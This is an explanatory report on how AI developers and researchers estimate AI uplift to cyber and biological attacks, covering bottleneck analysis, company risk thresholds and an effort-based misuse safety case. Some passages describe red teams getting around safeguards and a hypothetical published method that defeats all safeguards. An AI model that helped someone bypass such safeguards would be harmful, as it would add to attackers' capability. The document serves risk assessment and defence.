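Suppose a company will act if AI doubles the chance of a successful attack. Its testers examine four steps separately and find that AI multiplies the success rate at each by 1.3. Each gain is well below the company's threshold, but if the steps are independent, AI has multiplied the overall chance by almost 2.9.

Anthropic's early biology trials came close to such a limit. According to Anterola and colleagues, the company had chosen a twofold improvement in advance as its warning level. Participants' written protocols scored 1.82 times as high with Claude Opus 4 as without it, and 1.97 times as high with Opus 4.5. These ratios compare scores on a document, not success rates, so they can't validly be multiplied across steps, and the groups were small. But if 1.97 had been a ratio of success rates, a 2% gain at any other step would have raised the total above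 two. With a margin that narrow, the verdict depends on how much of the pathway the testers included.

Gains can also build up from one model to the next. Reflection gives a model its lowest risk rating, Limited, if it doesn't materially expand the threat beyond that from similar models people can already download. This is a sensible way to estimate what one release adds, but if ten successive releases each raised attackers' chance of success by 10%, each might pass as immaterial, and together they would multiply that chance by about 2.6. Someone also needs to compare each new model with a fixed baseline.

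Testing steps in combination avoids having to multiply the separate results. The security company Irregular supplied 50 hacking challenges for Beam; 40 test individual skills and ten require a long sequence of them. With both kinds of challenge, an assessor can check whether multiplying the separate results gives the right answer for the whole sequence. If a model completes three kinds of step 80%, 70% and 60% of the time, it should complete a sequence of all three about 34% of the time. A much lower rate would suggest that the model loses track between steps, and a much higher rate would suggest that what it learns at one step helps with the next.

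Anterola and colleagues base their proposed cyber threshold on a combined test. A company would have to strengthen its safeguards once a model could complete the whole simulated attack with a fixed computing budget. They require the lower end of a confidence interval for the completion rate to be above zero, so that a single lucky run can't trigger the threshold. But with the type of interval they chose, one completion is always enough to meet this requirement, no matter how many runs the testers make. Requiring the lower end to be at least 2% would serve their purpose better, since in ten runs it is 0.3% after one completion and 2.5% after two.

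### Google DeepMind's search for bottlenecks

Developers can't test every combination, so they must choose which steps to focus on. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, by Google DeepMind researchers, bases this choice on the resources an attacker needs for each phase. The researchers examined records of past incidents, including more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. These were individual uses of AI rather than separate attacks, and some were as minor as looking up a published flaw. The researchers then chose seven attack patterns: phishing, malware, denial of service, intercepting communications, attacks on flaws that nobody has fixed, and two common ways of attacking websites.

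They then asked ten of Google's security experts what it would take to repeat 13 famous attacks, including the WannaCry ransomware outbreak of 2017. For each phase, the experts estimated the days of work and the direct expenses. The researchers converted these estimates to money and called a phase a bottleneck if it accounted for at least 10% of the total cost.

| Phase | Average share of cost | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck |
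|---|---|---|
| Weaponization (preparing the tools) | 36% | 9 of 13 |
| Reconnaissance (studying the target) | 19% | 7 of 13 |
| Actions on objectives (the theft or damage) | 18% | 5 of 13 |
| Exploitation | 10% | 4 of 13 |
| Delivery | 8% | 4 of 13 |
| Command and control (directing the planted software) | 6% | 3 of 13 |
| Installation | 3% | 2 of 13 |

By this definition, attacks had an average of 2.6 bottlenecks, so a phase that DeepMind calls a bottleneck is worth a closer look but doesn't necessarily limit the whole pathway. The cost calculation resembles the time model. If AI eliminated the cost of weaponization, an attack with these average costs would still cost 64% as much as before. Eliminating the cost of a phase that makes up 10% of the total would save only 10%.

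Costs are also a poor guide to how often attackers fail. Sending a deceptive email is cheap, so an analysis of costs would make that phase look easy even if most recipients ignored the email. The researchers chose attacks with exceptionally large effects, so the sample shows little about where less successful attackers give up.

The Golden Gate Institute praised the study's data and called it far more comprehensive than its own work, but criticized the researchers for not considering how attackers and defenders would adjust to each other, leaving out "softer" work such as money laundering, and not predicting which kinds of attack would increase. These omissions could change the study's results. If AI halved the cost of a phishing attack, a gang could afford twice as many, but its income would double only if it could find the victims and move the money, and if companies didn't react. Laundering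 matters less for the 13 attacks whose costs the experts estimated, because most of them involved espionage, sabotage or stolen data.

### Why one attack's bottlenecks don't transfer to another

The DeepMind study's ranking of phases applies to one tier of actor, because its experts estimated costs for a Google security specialist of median skill working without AI. An amateur might be unable to build the tools at any price, and a state team might already own them.

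A test of one step also reflects only the models available at the time. Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of 50 challenges related to the bottlenecks. It did best at avoiding detection and similar tasks, with a 40% success rate, and worst at exploiting flaws, with 6%. In 2025 an assessor could reasonably have concluded from this that AI was of little use for exploiting flaws, but a year later Claude Mythos Preview and other models had made that conclusion obsolete. Assessors therefore need to repeat such rankings with every major release.

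Even attacks of the same type can have different bottlenecks. In the Golden Gate Institute's analysis of denial-of-service attacks, finding targets limits criminals who go after many small organizations, but not those who go after a few large ones.

Anterola and colleagues describe a more serious mismatch in their own work, between the ransomware model they borrowed success rates from and the simulated network takeover. The experts behind the ransomware model expected AI to help most with initial access and execution, but AI agents in the simulation got stuck spreading between machines and getting data out. Anterola and colleagues therefore call the borrowed overall rate of 0.084 a placeholder. The overall rate ranged from about 0.05 to 0.12 when they tried other rates for the two steps where agents got stuck.

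Part of this mismatch arises because the experts estimated where AI would add the most, while the simulation recorded where AI failed. AI could help a great deal with initial access and still fail at a later step, so both findings could be true of the same attack. The simulation also couldn't have identified initial access as a bottleneck, because it gives every agent a way in. Before reusing a ranking, an assessor should check what it measures as well as which attack it describes.

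### A biological threshold that counts only the hard stages

Anterola and colleagues try to account for the bottleneck in their proposed biological threshold. Companies would have to act only if most of the gain from AI came from acquisition, formulation and delivery. Without this restriction, the researchers argue, gains in planning could trigger the threshold without changing the chance of success. Expert-level scores on virology questions are also required, but only as a precondition, which current models already meet.

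The restriction fits poorly with their own formula. Suppose AI triples the success rate of planning and multiplies the rate at each of the three hard stages by 1.2. The overall chance of success rises more than fivefold, but the hard stages account for only about a third of the gain on a logarithmic scale, so the threshold might not apply. Ignoring planning is justified only if people already planned successfully without AI. The researchers point out that models now get nearly top marks on planning tests, but this shows that a newer model can hardly improve on an older one, not that people could plan well before either existed. The restriction makes more sense for comparing successive models than for comparing AI with no AI.

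In any case, nobody can apply the threshold yet. Anterola and colleagues looked for a biological test that covers the whole pathway, still leaves models room to improve, and has the confidence of people outside the company that runs it. They found none. Existing studies each supply part of what the threshold needs:

- RAND compared people with and without AI, but graded entire plans instead of estimating success at each stage.
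- Anthropic's trials come closer to covering the whole pathway, but outsiders can't repeat them.
- SaferAI collected estimates for each stage, but for cyberattacks.

Better surveys of experts could fill some of these gaps. A group led by the research organization FAR.AI is working on this for the European Union, though nobody could check the resulting estimates against past attacks. For now, the researchers call the threshold a "target specification," meaning a description of what a usable threshold would require.

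### Company thresholds

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, compared the levels of cyber capability at which companies promise stronger precautions. Anterola and colleagues made a similar comparison in July. The companies differ in whether they look at particular steps or at the whole attack:

| Company and date of framework | What the cyber threshold counts | Actor tier |
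|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High level (April 2025) | Removing existing bottlenecks to larger-scale attacks | None named |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Enough uplift to add expected harm on a severe scale | None named |
| Amazon (2025) | Material uplift in finding and exploiting valuable new flaws | Moderately skilled |
| Microsoft (2025) | Meaningful uplift in creating and carrying out highly disruptive attacks | Low to medium skill |
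| Anthropic (February 2026) | No cyber threshold | – |

Google DeepMind's threshold refers to harm, so applying it requires assessing the entire pathway. Amazon's covers only finding and exploiting flaws, which is easier to test, but a model could cross it even if another step kept attacks from increasing. Whether a company has a threshold at all also matters. GPT-5.5 completed two of ten runs of the simulated network attack, and OpenAI introduced safeguards under its framework. Claude Mythos Preview completed six, but Anthropic had no cyber threshold for it to cross.

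OpenAI is the only company in the table to mention bottlenecks. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the High level if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations." Its two examples are automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets and automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. Whether the second removes a bottleneck depends on the attacker. Criminals who already have more flaws than they can use may still be short of people to launder money. The word "existing" also makes the threshold depend on the date, since the same ability might remove a bottleneck one year and make no difference the next.

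A model reaches the company's higher level, Critical, if it can find and exploit flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal. The definition doesn't mention bottlenecks. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that early tests could not rule out this level for Astra, a model then in development. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on September 1, after more tests, that Astra had reached it. Such an ability justifies precautions before anyone knows which step limits attackers, but finding it in a test doesn't show how much harm will follow.

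These definitions may change. In May, OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, but Constantin (2026) reported that by August it was rewriting the framework after the Hugging Face breach.

Anthropic's biological thresholds show why the word "help" is hard to rely on. The higher threshold covers models that significantly help capable groups make and use weapons far deadlier than past catastrophes. In April 2026 the company conceded that, read literally, this describes many existing models. It argued that the literal reading didn't match the danger it had in mind, and said it would probably revise the wording. Help with one step can be significant without bringing a weapon much closer, so a threshold needs to specify what the help must enable someone to complete.

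### Measuring the whole pathway by effort

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, avoid multiplying steps altogether. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk stays below a chosen level. Theirs concerns novices who use an AI assistant, and it treats the whole pathway as a question of how much time someone is willing to spend:

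expected harm per year = attempts per year × harm per success × average chance of success, given the time people spend.

Experts estimate how the chance of success grows with time, first without AI and then with an assistant that answers every request. A *red team*, people the developer pays to get around its safeguards, measures how much time the safeguards add. Uplift is the expected harm with the safeguarded assistant minus the expected harm with no assistant.

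In an invented case, 100 people a year make an attempt, and getting around the safeguards costs each of them three months:

| Time each person will spend | People | Success without AI | Success with AI, no safeguards | Success with AI and safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 80 | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 6 months | 15 | 2% | 10% | 4% |
| 24 months | 5 | 20% | 40% | 38% |
| Expected successes per year | | 1.3 | 4.3 | 2.5 |

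AI adds 3.0 successful attacks a year without safeguards and 1.2 with them. The safeguards stop all the impatient people but barely slow the patient ones, so the five most persistent people account for three-quarters of the attacks AI still adds. A test that reported only the average delay would not show this.

Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model and acknowledge that some of its assumptions are false. It assumes that AI affects risk only by saving time, so it would miss AI that helped someone obtain equipment they could not have obtained even with unlimited time. It also keeps the number of attempts fixed, although easier attacks may attract more people. Developers can allow for these errors by choosing cautious numbers, but then they may restrict a harmless AI model.

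The model also shows how a change elsewhere in the pathway can undermine a safety case. In one simulation, somebody publishes a method that defeats all the safeguards. Risk takes three months to exceed the limit, so a developer that can respond in one has enough time. But risk rises that slowly only because attacks take a long time to complete. If laboratory automation made the physical work much faster, the same developer might respond too late, even though neither its AI nor its safeguards had changed. Clymer and colleagues therefore expect developers to revise their safety cases when parts of the pathway unrelated to AI get easier.

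### What an assessor should report

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* recommends that developers publish how well people do alone, how well the AI does alone and how well they do together, with uplift ratios and confidence intervals. These numbers measure performance on one task. To draw a conclusion about overall risk from them, an assessor also has to make assumptions about the rest of the pathway, and readers need to know those assumptions to check the conclusion.

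The assessor should therefore set out which steps attackers have to complete and where they have a choice of routes. Jackson and colleagues propose doing this with a Bayesian network, a diagram that links events by how likely each one makes the others. When a new test changes one estimate, the assessor can recalculate the rest. The assessor should also name the step expected to become the next bottleneck and the result that would change the verdict. For the Beam trial, such a statement might include the following:

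- The assumed structure is that an attacker needs a plan, materials, successful laboratory work and a means of delivery. Acquisition and delivery may each have several routes, and an accomplice could supply the plan.
- For people with no background in science, the plan is the current bottleneck. The trial provides no evidence about trained biologists.
- If a later model gives such people workable plans, laboratory work will probably be the next bottleneck, since few beginners in the Active Site trial completed all the core tasks.
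- The verdict would change if two out of ten similar people produced a plan that experts judged workable, using either Beam or a version without its refusal training. If only one person in a hundred could do this, two successes in a group of ten would occur less than 1% of the time.
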